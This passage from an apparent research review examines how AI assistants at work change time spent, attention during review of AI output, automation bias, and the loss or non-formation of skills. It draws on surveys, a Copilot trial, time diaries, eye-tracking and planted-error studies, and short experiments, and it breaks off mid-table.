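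Park and colleagues also point to London taxi drivers, who learn the city's streets by heart. The rear part of the hippocampus is larger in these drivers than in bus drivers who follow fixed routes, and the difference grows with years on the job. Trainees who failed to qualify don't show this difference, which makes it less likely that people with large hippocampi simply become taxi drivers. Park and colleagues say it rules that out, but the trainees who pass may be those whose brains respond well to training. The taxi drivers show what years of intensive practice can build, but most people who use GPS never had that skill to lose.

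### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Diaries could record television's effect because people spent less time on other activities when they watched it. A standard diary of the engineer's afternoon would show no displacement, because an AI agent can take over the most instructive part of an activity without changing how long it lasts. The television studies show that people can spend less time on an activity and keep the skill, but people who use AI may spend as much time on an activity as before and still lose the skill.

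The same-need principle also has harsher implications at work. Children kept playing outdoors because watching a football match isn't much like playing in one. But a company wants an engineer to debug because it needs working software, and an agent that supplies working software meets that need. Managers may give little weight to the engineer's own need to stay good at debugging when they assign work. Some engineers will keep debugging because they enjoy it, much as people still bake bread, but that isn't a reliable way to make sure payment systems are checked.

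Television also changed slowly enough to study. Himmelweit and colleagues found that children settled into a viewing routine within three months, and that even a second channel hardly changed how many hours they watched. Book reading recovered because books did things television couldn't, and that remained true for years. By contrast, engineers who take a task back from AI agents this year because the agents do it badly may hand it over again next year. Coyle and colleagues note that people take up digital tools and AI far faster than they took up household appliances, which took decades to spread. If researchers copied the Norwich design and returned after a year, many of their participants would be using a quite different product.

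Finally, it is getting harder to find people who haven't used AI. Williams got to Notel in its last autumn without television, when its residents had no other way to watch. An office that bans AI agents today may still have many employees who use chatbots on their phones. Researchers could look for a site comparable to Norwich among companies that are about to introduce agents, but before the agents arrive, they would have to measure how employees already use AI.

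## Where the time of AI users has gone so far

People who use AI at work typically say it saves them an hour or two a week, but American time diaries suggest that people in the jobs most exposed to AI have been working longer. Both findings could be right, because they come from different people answering different questions in different years.

### Hours saved, by workers' own account

Bick and two colleagues run the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), AI users in the survey reported saving an average of 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week. A third of daily users reported saving at least four hours, compared with about one in ten of those who used AI one day a week.

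The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports similar savings from a survey in March 2026. It asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it:

| Time saved in the week | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
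| None | 10% |
| AI took extra time | 3% |

The average saving across these bands is roughly two hours if people in the top band saved six hours each, and about 2.6 hours if they saved ten. The average therefore depends heavily on a small group whose exact savings are unknown.

In a summer 2026 survey of 20,275 American workers, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026, *AI and Time at Work*) found that 45% used AI for their jobs at least once a month, and 33% said it saved them at least an hour a week. But half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers. In information and technology, 74% of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs. The respondents came from an online panel that anyone could join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that a small share of workers accounts for much of the time saved.

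Most people probably won't lose a skill by using AI to save two hours a week, but a worker who saves eight or more hours has handed at least a fifth of a 40-hour week to AI.

These surveys mostly rely on counterfactual questions, which proved unreliable in METR's 2025 trial, so they are better for identifying who saves the most time than for estimating the total hours saved.

### What Korean workers did with the time

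Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, also examined what happened to people's output. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, of whom 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work and 37.4% had used it in the past week. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, then said how AI had changed the weekly time each task took. Suh and Oh divided the total change by the hours people worked, excluding breaks and idle time.

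Working time fell by 3.8% among workers who had used AI in the past week. Because 37.4% of workers had used it, this amounts to a 1.4% fall across all workers. About half of the users reported almost no change, while a few reported time savings of more than 20%.

Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job, such as longer breaks, because many have a fixed amount to produce and no reason to produce more.

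The figures don't quite establish that, though it is plausible. A correlation of zero means people who saved more time did not increase their output more than others. If every user had produced 10% more, however much time they saved, the correlation would still be zero. In fact, 36% of users said they produced less than before, which Suh and Oh attribute partly to inexperience with the tools.

The increase in leisure also looks too small to account for all the time saved. In a 40-hour week, a saving of 3.8% is about an hour and a half, but leisure on the job rose by only 1.3 percentage points of users' time at work, or about half an hour. Some people may have spent the other hour on different tasks or gone home earlier.

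Less experienced workers saved more time. Among Korean AI users, 20 fewer years of experience went with about 1.9 percentage points more time saved. If this holds elsewhere, the people handing over the most work are often those who still have the most to learn from it. Lazer and colleagues found that only 25% of American workers aged 18 to 24 saved an hour a week, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 44. This seems to contradict the Korean result, but their figures cover all workers, including the many young people in jobs where AI is little use, whereas the Korean comparison covers only AI users and accounts for their occupations.

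### An assistant that cut email but not meetings

The trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant avoids guesswork by assigning access at random and taking times from software records. An early report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered 56 firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a later analysis, covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half received Copilot, and the paper compares how each group's habits changed over the following six months.

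Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. That average includes people who hardly touched it, since the typical worker with access used it in only about four weeks out of ten. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimate a cut of 3.6 hours, or 31%, using this calculation:

effect on regular users = effect of having access ÷ share of workers whom access turned into regular users

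The two estimates imply that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6). The 3.6-hour estimate attributes the whole effect to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved some time.

Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. They also spent about 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours. Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

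The early report suggested that Copilot might have made meetings more useful, leading people to do more of their work in them and cancelling out any time saved. The later analysis tested this and found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended. It favors the explanation that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical worker in the trial had only one close coworker with Copilot. This explanation is better, and it suggests that meetings could still get shorter once whole teams have an assistant.

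Workers also gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. This measure would count the payments engineer's time whether she was tracing a fault or scrolling through her phone. The records show that email took up less of the day, but not what workers did instead.

Workers' own reports fit the trial fairly well. In Kemp's Gallup survey, frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, and most noticed no change in how much they collaborate. In separate Gallup figures from 2026, the most common uses of AI at work were writing and editing (51% of users) and search or research (49%). People seem to spend less time on the activities they use AI for, and about as much time as before on activities that involve other people.

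This does not mean that people work fewer hours overall. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* cites a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings.

### Time spent checking and fixing AI output

People spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its output. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, that this "verification burden" differs from the effort of making something. Someone writing a report can usually tell when it is finished, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it is much harder to know when to stop.

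The headline on that article claims that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains, but Feigh explains why checking is hard without showing how long it takes. The available figures are weak. Tech.co, a technology news site, estimates in *What Is the AI Rework Tax?* that businesses spend 26% of the time they think they save with AI on reviewing and correcting its work. If so, a business that believes it saves ten hours really saves 7.4. But the ten hours is the business's own guess, and any error in it carries over into the 2.6 hours of reviewing and correcting.

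It is often unclear whether people subtract checking time before they report a saving. Suppose the agent spares the engineer 60 minutes of writing and she spends 15 minutes reading the result. She has saved 45 minutes, but she could easily answer "an hour" because she no longer does the writing. Asking separately about time spent prompting, waiting and checking would avoid this.

The best measurement still comes from METR's screen recordings, in which developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since that trial, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement at scale.

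Checking AI output can be important work, but news coverage tends to treat it as waste. Cawley (2026), for example, is titled *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*. When an engineer finds that an agent's code charges a customer twice, that is arguably the most important work she does all day, and it may be the only practice she gets. If her checking time falls from an hour a day to ten minutes, the agent may have improved or she may have stopped reading closely, and her employer would record the same productivity gain either way.

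### Longer days in exposed jobs

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of the time savings that workers report. The researchers used American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering 124,385 people outside the technology sector. The diaries don't record AI use, so the researchers estimated how exposed each person's occupation was to AI.

They began with about 9,000 of the most heavily cited AI patents. For each year, they gave a GPT model the text of each new patent and the list of tasks in each occupation, and had it score how closely the two matched, from 1 to 10. They added up each occupation's scores over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. Management analysts and managers of computer systems came near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom. They then estimated:

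weekly work hours = *b* × occupation's exposure rank + personal characteristics, industry, state and date + error

The estimate of *b* was 0.045, so someone in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure worked about 2.25 hours a week more (0.045 × 50) and had about 1.55 hours less leisure than a similar person in an occupation at the 25th. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the difference in work fell to 1.15 hours.

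They also compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, this time measuring exposure by whether ChatGPT could help with an occupation's tasks. The same 50-point difference in exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

Exposure measures what technology could do for an occupation, not what a particular worker does. The payments engineer and a colleague who refuses to use AI would get the same score. Apart from changes in patents, so would an engineer in 2005, when AI did things like complete a half-typed word. The score is useful because workers can't choose it as they choose whether to use AI, so it avoids the problem of keen early adopters. But anything else that lengthened the working day in highly exposed occupations could be mistaken for an effect of AI. For example, many office workers were returning from working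 at home in 2022 and 2023, and the adjustments for industry and state would not remove a change that affected some occupations more than others.

The ChatGPT estimate also seems too large for AI users alone to have produced it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work by late 2024. Even on the generous assumption that such use in 2023 was 25 percentage points more common in the more exposed occupations, users would have had to work an average of 15 more hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.25) if only their hours had changed.

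Jiang and colleagues offer one way around this, because AI can lengthen the working day of someone who never uses it. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, working hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring software, but not among the self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them. This comparison makes the general finding more believable, but it also means that the extra hours may have little to do with people handing work to an assistant.

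### More leisure browsing at home

Blank and colleagues identified AI use from the 2021 to 2024 browsing records of home computers in more than 200,000 American households. Unlike the chat logs behind Google's ATLAS, these records show what people did online before they first tried ChatGPT and what else they did afterwards. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT.

Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from those that don't. For example, someone who has just lost a job might start using it for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used differences in what people browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They calculated the share of each household's time that went to websites where ChatGPT could later do at least four of the five main activities, such as homework help. Households with a higher share were more likely to adopt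 ChatGPT, for reasons presumably unrelated to events in their lives in 2023 or 2024.

Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT between 2022 and 2024 greatly increased leisure browsing and left time on productive websites unchanged, even counting time on ChatGPT itself. "Productive" here means unpaid but useful activities such as studying, shopping and looking for work. People mostly used ChatGPT in the middle of such activities, so the researchers conclude that it made them more efficient and freed time for leisure.

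The size of the effect is hard to believe. Households with about 2.7 times the exposure were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 2.9% more. Attributing all of that extra growth to the additional adopters means dividing one small number by another:

0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The result is in logarithms, so it implies that adopters multiplied their leisure browsing by about 4.5 (e^1.5). If the households' 2021 habits affected their later leisure in any other way, even slightly, dividing by 0.019 would magnify that effect about fifty times.

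It is also unclear where the time came from. Productive browsing stayed the same while total browsing rose, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something away from the computer. If people had instead finished their online chores faster and relaxed with the time they saved, their productive browsing should have fallen. The extra browsing could have replaced sleep, television, housework, or the same browsing on a phone, which the data don't include. Blank and colleagues warn against extending their results to everything people do at home.

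People may lose practice at a skill even if their productive time stays the same. For example, a student who used to spend an hour comparing sources on one research question may now spend that hour asking ChatGPT about four questions.

### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity rather than for company.

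Participants who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, but the effect was small, at about 0.1 standard deviations. They also met more people in person. The difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Such explicit comments appeared in only 7.7% of responses, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

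People who gave up AI did not work significantly longer. If AI saves its users two hours a week, they should have needed more time without it, but the trial was probably too small to detect the difference. The reported results are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.11 standard deviations in daily working time. If one standard deviation is four hours, that is about 26 minutes a day, or roughly the saving that users report in the Real-Time Population Survey. People may also have postponed work they would rather do with AI, since they only had to wait two weeks.

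The participants had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many people who depend on it for their jobs. People in the one-day group were also more likely to drop out before the final survey (26%, compared with 14%). Zhao and colleagues report that adjusting for this made little difference.

### How "shorter" and "longer" can both be right

| Study | People and period | How it measured time | Main result |
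|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | US AI users, 2024 | Workers' own estimates | 5.4% of work hours saved |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, 2025 | Workers' own estimates for each task | Users' working time down 3.8% |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Office workers at 66 firms, 2023–24 | Software records, with access assigned at random | Email down 1.3 hours a week, meetings unchanged |
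| Jiang and colleagues | US workers outside technology, 2004–23 | One diary day each, compared by occupation | 2.25 more work hours a week in more exposed jobs |
| Blank and colleagues | US households, 2022–24 | Browsing on home computers | More leisure browsing, productive browsing unchanged |
| Zhao and colleagues | US ChatGPT users, 2026 | Daily reports, with two weeks' abstention assigned at random | No significant change in working time |

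Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate time saved from hours worked:

change in hours worked = time spent on extra work − time saved on existing work

Suppose the agent saves the engineer six hours a week on changes she already had to make, and her manager then gives her eight hours' worth of new ones. She can truthfully say in a survey that AI saved her six hours, even though her time diary shows that she worked two hours more that week.

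Employers seem to be asking for more work. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers at places where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25% at places where only a few people use it. Some of that gap may exist because companies that adopt AI quickly differ from others in other ways. In a poll commissioned by Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more, and 26% had put the time they saved into extra work (EconoTimes, *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 2026).

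The year of the study matters for the same reason. Bick expects workers to be able to take it easier only until their employers notice. The Korean workers may still have been in that period in 2025, so a repeat of the survey might find less leisure on the job. Seniority could matter too. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses about whether AI shortens the working day, perhaps because a manager who saves an hour can decide to go home.

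The studies also define work differently. The Korean survey excludes breaks from working time, so an extra half-hour of breaks would lower the engineer's recorded hours. She would probably still tell an American interviewer that she worked from nine to five, and her diary would then show no change.

The findings on leisure can be reconciled. In Jiang and colleagues' diaries, people in jobs exposed to AI spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, but about the same amount of time on screen-based leisure. Blank and colleagues found that people spent more leisure time at the computer and less time on some activity away from it. Someone who works a little longer, sees friends less and browses more in the evening would fit both findings. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of each other without AI, which is also consistent with this pattern. However, the three studies cover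 different people, and none tracked all of these changes in any one person.

The Copilot trial, which found a modest time saving on one activity, is the strongest evidence that AI has changed how people spend their time at work. There isn't yet good evidence that using AI has made the working week shorter or longer overall.

### None of these studies measured practice

None of the studies in the table measured how much people practised their judgement or tested how well they worked without AI. Suh and Oh asked whether each task gave people a sense of achievement, but a task can be satisfying without requiring much judgement. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who took the long break from AI felt more competent two weeks afterwards than those who had stopped for only a day, but people can feel more competent without getting better at their work.

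In the Korean survey, the largest time saving on any task, 11.8%, was on problem-solving and data analysis, which probably involves more judgement than most of the others. About 70% of the time a typical user saved came from a single task. The engineer might therefore report saving only 4% of her week, nearly all of it on debugging. If debugging used to take up a tenth of her time, she now spends about 40% less time on it.

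## Measuring attention while AI does the work

The practice the payments engineer gets from checking an agent's work depends on how closely she attends to it. Her diary and usage log might both show 50 minutes of review whether she traced what the code does when the bank's reply doesn't arrive or scrolled through it while planning dinner.

### Asking people whether they thought critically

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had used it for and reported thinking critically about 555 of them (59%).

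People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50), which would lower a 60% chance of critical thinking to about 43%. Confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made almost no difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. An engineer who distrusts AI in general can therefore still accept its retry code with little scrutiny because she thinks retry code is easy.

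All of these findings are self-reported, and nobody watched the participants work or checked what the AI had given them. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. This confusion could produce much of the main result, because people who are confident in the AI are probably happy with its answers more often.

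Even if the reports are accurate, less critical thinking isn't always a mistake. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and saw nothing in the task to think critically about, which seems reasonable. The survey can't distinguish cases like this from cases where someone should have checked more carefully.

Surveys of software developers have the same limits. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned engineers twice, six months apart, and the engineers reported a shift from creating code to verifying it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most of 203 developers said that coding agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. These answers don't show how carefully developers checked the code, because a reviewer can find a day of approvals exhausting without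 reading any of the changes properly.

### Interrupting people at random moments

Experience sampling relies less on memory. A phone or computer prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and attending to. Researchers often divide the day into blocks and choose a random moment within each, so that the prompts cover the whole day but people can't predict them. The engineer might report whether an agent is working for her, and whether she is reading its output, waiting for it or thinking about something else. If she answers every prompt, the share of prompts at which she reports reading estimates the share of her time spent reading.

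People answer most prompts. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies of adolescents and young adults, found an average response rate of 91% for daily diaries and 77% for several prompts a day. The true rates may be lower, because 13 of the 48 studies dropped some participants from their analyses. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found an average of 79%, but estimates that the rate in a new study could fall between 49% and 93%.

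Missing answers bias the results most when the chance of answering depends on attention. Suppose the engineer reads closely for half of her review time and skims for the rest. If she answers 60% of prompts while reading closely and 90% while skimming, only 40% of her answers will report close reading (0.30 ÷ 0.75). The prompts also interrupt the concentration they are meant to measure.

Random prompts rarely land on short activities. If a worker received eight prompts in an eight-hour day and spent 50 minutes on review, an average of 0.83 prompts would arrive during review. At a 77% response rate, that would yield about 0.64 answers a day, so collecting 30 answers about review would take about 47 working days.

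Researchers could instead prompt her just after she approves a change and ask what it would do if the bank's reply never arrived. That question has a right answer, unlike "Did you read this carefully?" But she would soon learn to expect such questions and start reading changes with the aim of answering them.

A field study at the software company SAP came fairly close to this kind of measurement. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers wrote down when each task started and ended, how mentally demanding and productive it felt, and whether they used generative AI. A fuller report, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), says the researchers observed 22 developers over four days. However, the developers described whole tasks, so they could easily have left out ten minutes of mind-wandering. Lee and colleagues suggest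 that companies build experience sampling into their AI tools, which would at least let survey prompts arrive while people are using the tools.

### Other tabs, phones and other agents

A diary's secondary-activity field can record divided attention, such as answering email while an agent runs, but it misses brief switches just as easily as it misses brief prompts. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people agents to build small web tools or make video clips. The typical wait for an agent was just over a minute. They had also interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven said they used their phones or social media.

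Software can log when people switch tabs. Pu and colleagues found that participants using the ordinary interface left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs. They texted, shopped and answered questions from their managers. When they also had Sidecar, a chat window beside the agent where they could discuss the task while it ran, they left in only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs.

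This log can overstate or understate attention to the task. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone. Others left the tab to work on the task, such as by asking another AI to suggest names for the restaurant in their video. Many participants using Sidecar said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the agent's code. They stayed on the page more, but may have checked the code less.

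Window-switching is even harder to interpret when a developer runs several agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 8 of 14 developers said they most often worked with three AI coding sessions at once, and developers often started extra sessions to fill waiting time. An engineer who leaves one agent's window may be neglecting that agent or catching another agent's mistake. To tell which, researchers would have to log all her windows and know which agent needed her attention at the time.

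### Time on the page and movements of the eye

Dwell time, how long something stays open in front of a person, is easy to get from a screen recording. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers using a coding agent on an unfamiliar program. Afterwards, the developers explained what they had done and how their code worked. Three AI models graded the explanations, checking each developer's account of the code against the code they had submitted.

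One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding and admitted not really looking at any files. This developer watched the agent work for 11.7% of the session. Another developer watched for 38% of the session and explained their code well, though it passed only 31 tests. Across the whole group, the share of time spent watching was 16 percentage points higher among the five developers who understood more.

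This fits the idea that watching helps people understand, but with ten people it could easily be chance. People who understand more may also find the agent's work more interesting to watch. Qiao and colleagues warn that an open window doesn't prove attention, since people can be looking elsewhere, and that people can read without touching the mouse.

Eye tracking removes some of that doubt. An eye tracker records fixations (pauses on one point) and saccades (quick jumps between those points). Researchers often treat a fixation as a sign that someone is processing what they see, and short saccades as a sign of detailed reading.

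*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 15 seconds or 60% for one 25-line passage, but the length of their saccades (the eye's quick jumps between points) hardly changed. Many had said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that these reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

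That conclusion may be too harsh. Someone who reads a passage twice makes eye movements of the same length as someone who reads it once, and may well understand it better. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. They planted faults in the files but didn't score whether reviewers found them, so we don't know whether the extra 15 seconds helped.

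People can look at a fault without recognising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, physiological signals and actions, and asked how confident they were. Participants were often highly confident while missing the defect. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. An eye tracker can show that an engineer looked at a faulty retry, but not whether she realised it would charge a customer twice.

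### Planting errors

Researchers can also plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If they had objected at random, the two rates would have been about the same, so they were clearly paying some attention. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

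Unless researchers check people's judgments against known errors, they can mistake greater speed and confidence for better oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Planted errors have to resemble the errors that matter, because an engineer who spots a misspelled variable may still miss code that charges a customer twice. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may become unusually alert. Researchers must also remove every planted error before the code reaches customers, so the test is easier to run on a copy of the system than in live work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes how much oversight research already relies on artificial checking tasks.

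A missed error also doesn't reveal why the reviewer missed it.

### Three problems that look alike

Suppose a second AI passes the change that charges customers twice, and the engineer then approves it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three problems that could explain her mistake:

- She has lost track of the situation. She was running three agents and forgot that this change affected retries.
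- She deferred to the second AI, though she would have found the fault without its verdict.
- She no longer has the skill to recognise the fault.

Deferring in this way is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the AI didn't prompt you to.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. But these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how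 many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misread unaided.

A comparison with unaided performance is better evidence of deference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided baseline. A lack of skill can't explain that drop, because it would have lowered the baseline too.

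Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers with and without their AI checker, and counting false alarms as well as catches. In one of their simulated examples, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases each time. They measure how well reviewers tell faulty cases from sound ones as:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases flagged)

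Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The formula gives a d′ of 2.99 with the checker and 1.645 without it. In their model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up, so the checker's own d′ is 2.5 (2.99² − 1.645² ≈ 2.5²). Alone, the checker would catch about 80% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

A team that copied the checker would therefore still catch 80% of errors, which might reassure a manager. That figure would be the same whether the reviewers had skill but deferred to the checker or had no skill to add.

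To tell the three problems apart, researchers can use planted errors that the AI checker has missed and change one condition at a time. In this invented example, each test has 20 new errors of similar difficulty, and false alarms stay the same throughout:

| The reviewer's problem | Ordinary work, AI verdict shown | After a full briefing, AI verdict shown | After a full briefing, AI verdict hidden | Same as previous column, a year earlier |
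|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the situation | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Defers to the AI | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Has lost the skill | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

All three reviewers catch eight errors in ordinary work. One had lost track of what the agent was doing and why, and a briefing is enough to help. Another defers to the verdict, and hiding it helps. The third has lost the skill, so neither remedy helps her. Only the earlier test shows that she once had the skill. If she had also caught eight errors on that test a year ago, she would be untrained rather than deskilled.

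Real results will be less clear, because one person can have all three problems. Hiding the verdict may also make people try harder, because they know nobody else has checked. Some of the improvement would then come from extra effort.

Small changes in skill are hard to detect this way. With 20 errors in each test, a fall from 16 catches to 14 could easily be chance. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are enough to separate a group that catches half of errors from one that catches 90%, but not to reliably detect the loss of skill in their simulated reviewers after a single period without practice.

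## Whether less practice weakens unaided judgement

In randomised experiments, people who have been getting answers from an AI usually do worse once it is taken away. But most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, and many tested people who were learning something new, so they are better evidence about skills people fail to build than about skills experienced workers lose. Studies of experienced workers are weaker and their results conflict, and few studies of either kind measured how much practice people lost.

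### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

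The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the group that had worked alone throughout. It also skipped more of them (20%, compared with 11%).

A flaw in the design probably exaggerated that gap. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar containing nothing new, so that both groups had something taken away before the test. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

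A third experiment used reading comprehension questions. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and the comparison group 89%.

Skipped problems account for about half of the gap in all three experiments. Someone who skips a problem may be able to solve it, so a good part of the effect could be unwillingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find the same work more of an effort after watching an AI finish problems in seconds. Unwillingness would still matter for the payments engineer, but her employer could probably get her to try harder more easily than it could restore a lost skill.

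The way people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and the 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. These groups had scored about the same on the first three problems, but three easy problems can't distinguish good students from very good ones, and people who choose not to use an available AI may be unusually motivated.

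Liu and colleagues think the AI took away chances to practise. The study's design makes that likely, but they assumed it and did not report how long participants spent working problems out. They also tested people immediately, so the study does not show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

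The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

This experiment measured practice with screen recordings, which showed that developers with AI spent much less time actively coding. But within each group, the developers who spent longer coding scored lower on the quiz, because experienced programmers needed less time and already knew more. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it. Time at the keyboard is therefore a poor measure of practice, even when researchers record it accurately.

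Running into errors may matter more. The typical developer without AI hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, and developers had to work out what they had misunderstood before they could go on. That would explain the gap in debugging, though Shen and Tamkin didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI access.

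They also sorted the AI users by what they asked for:

| How developers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
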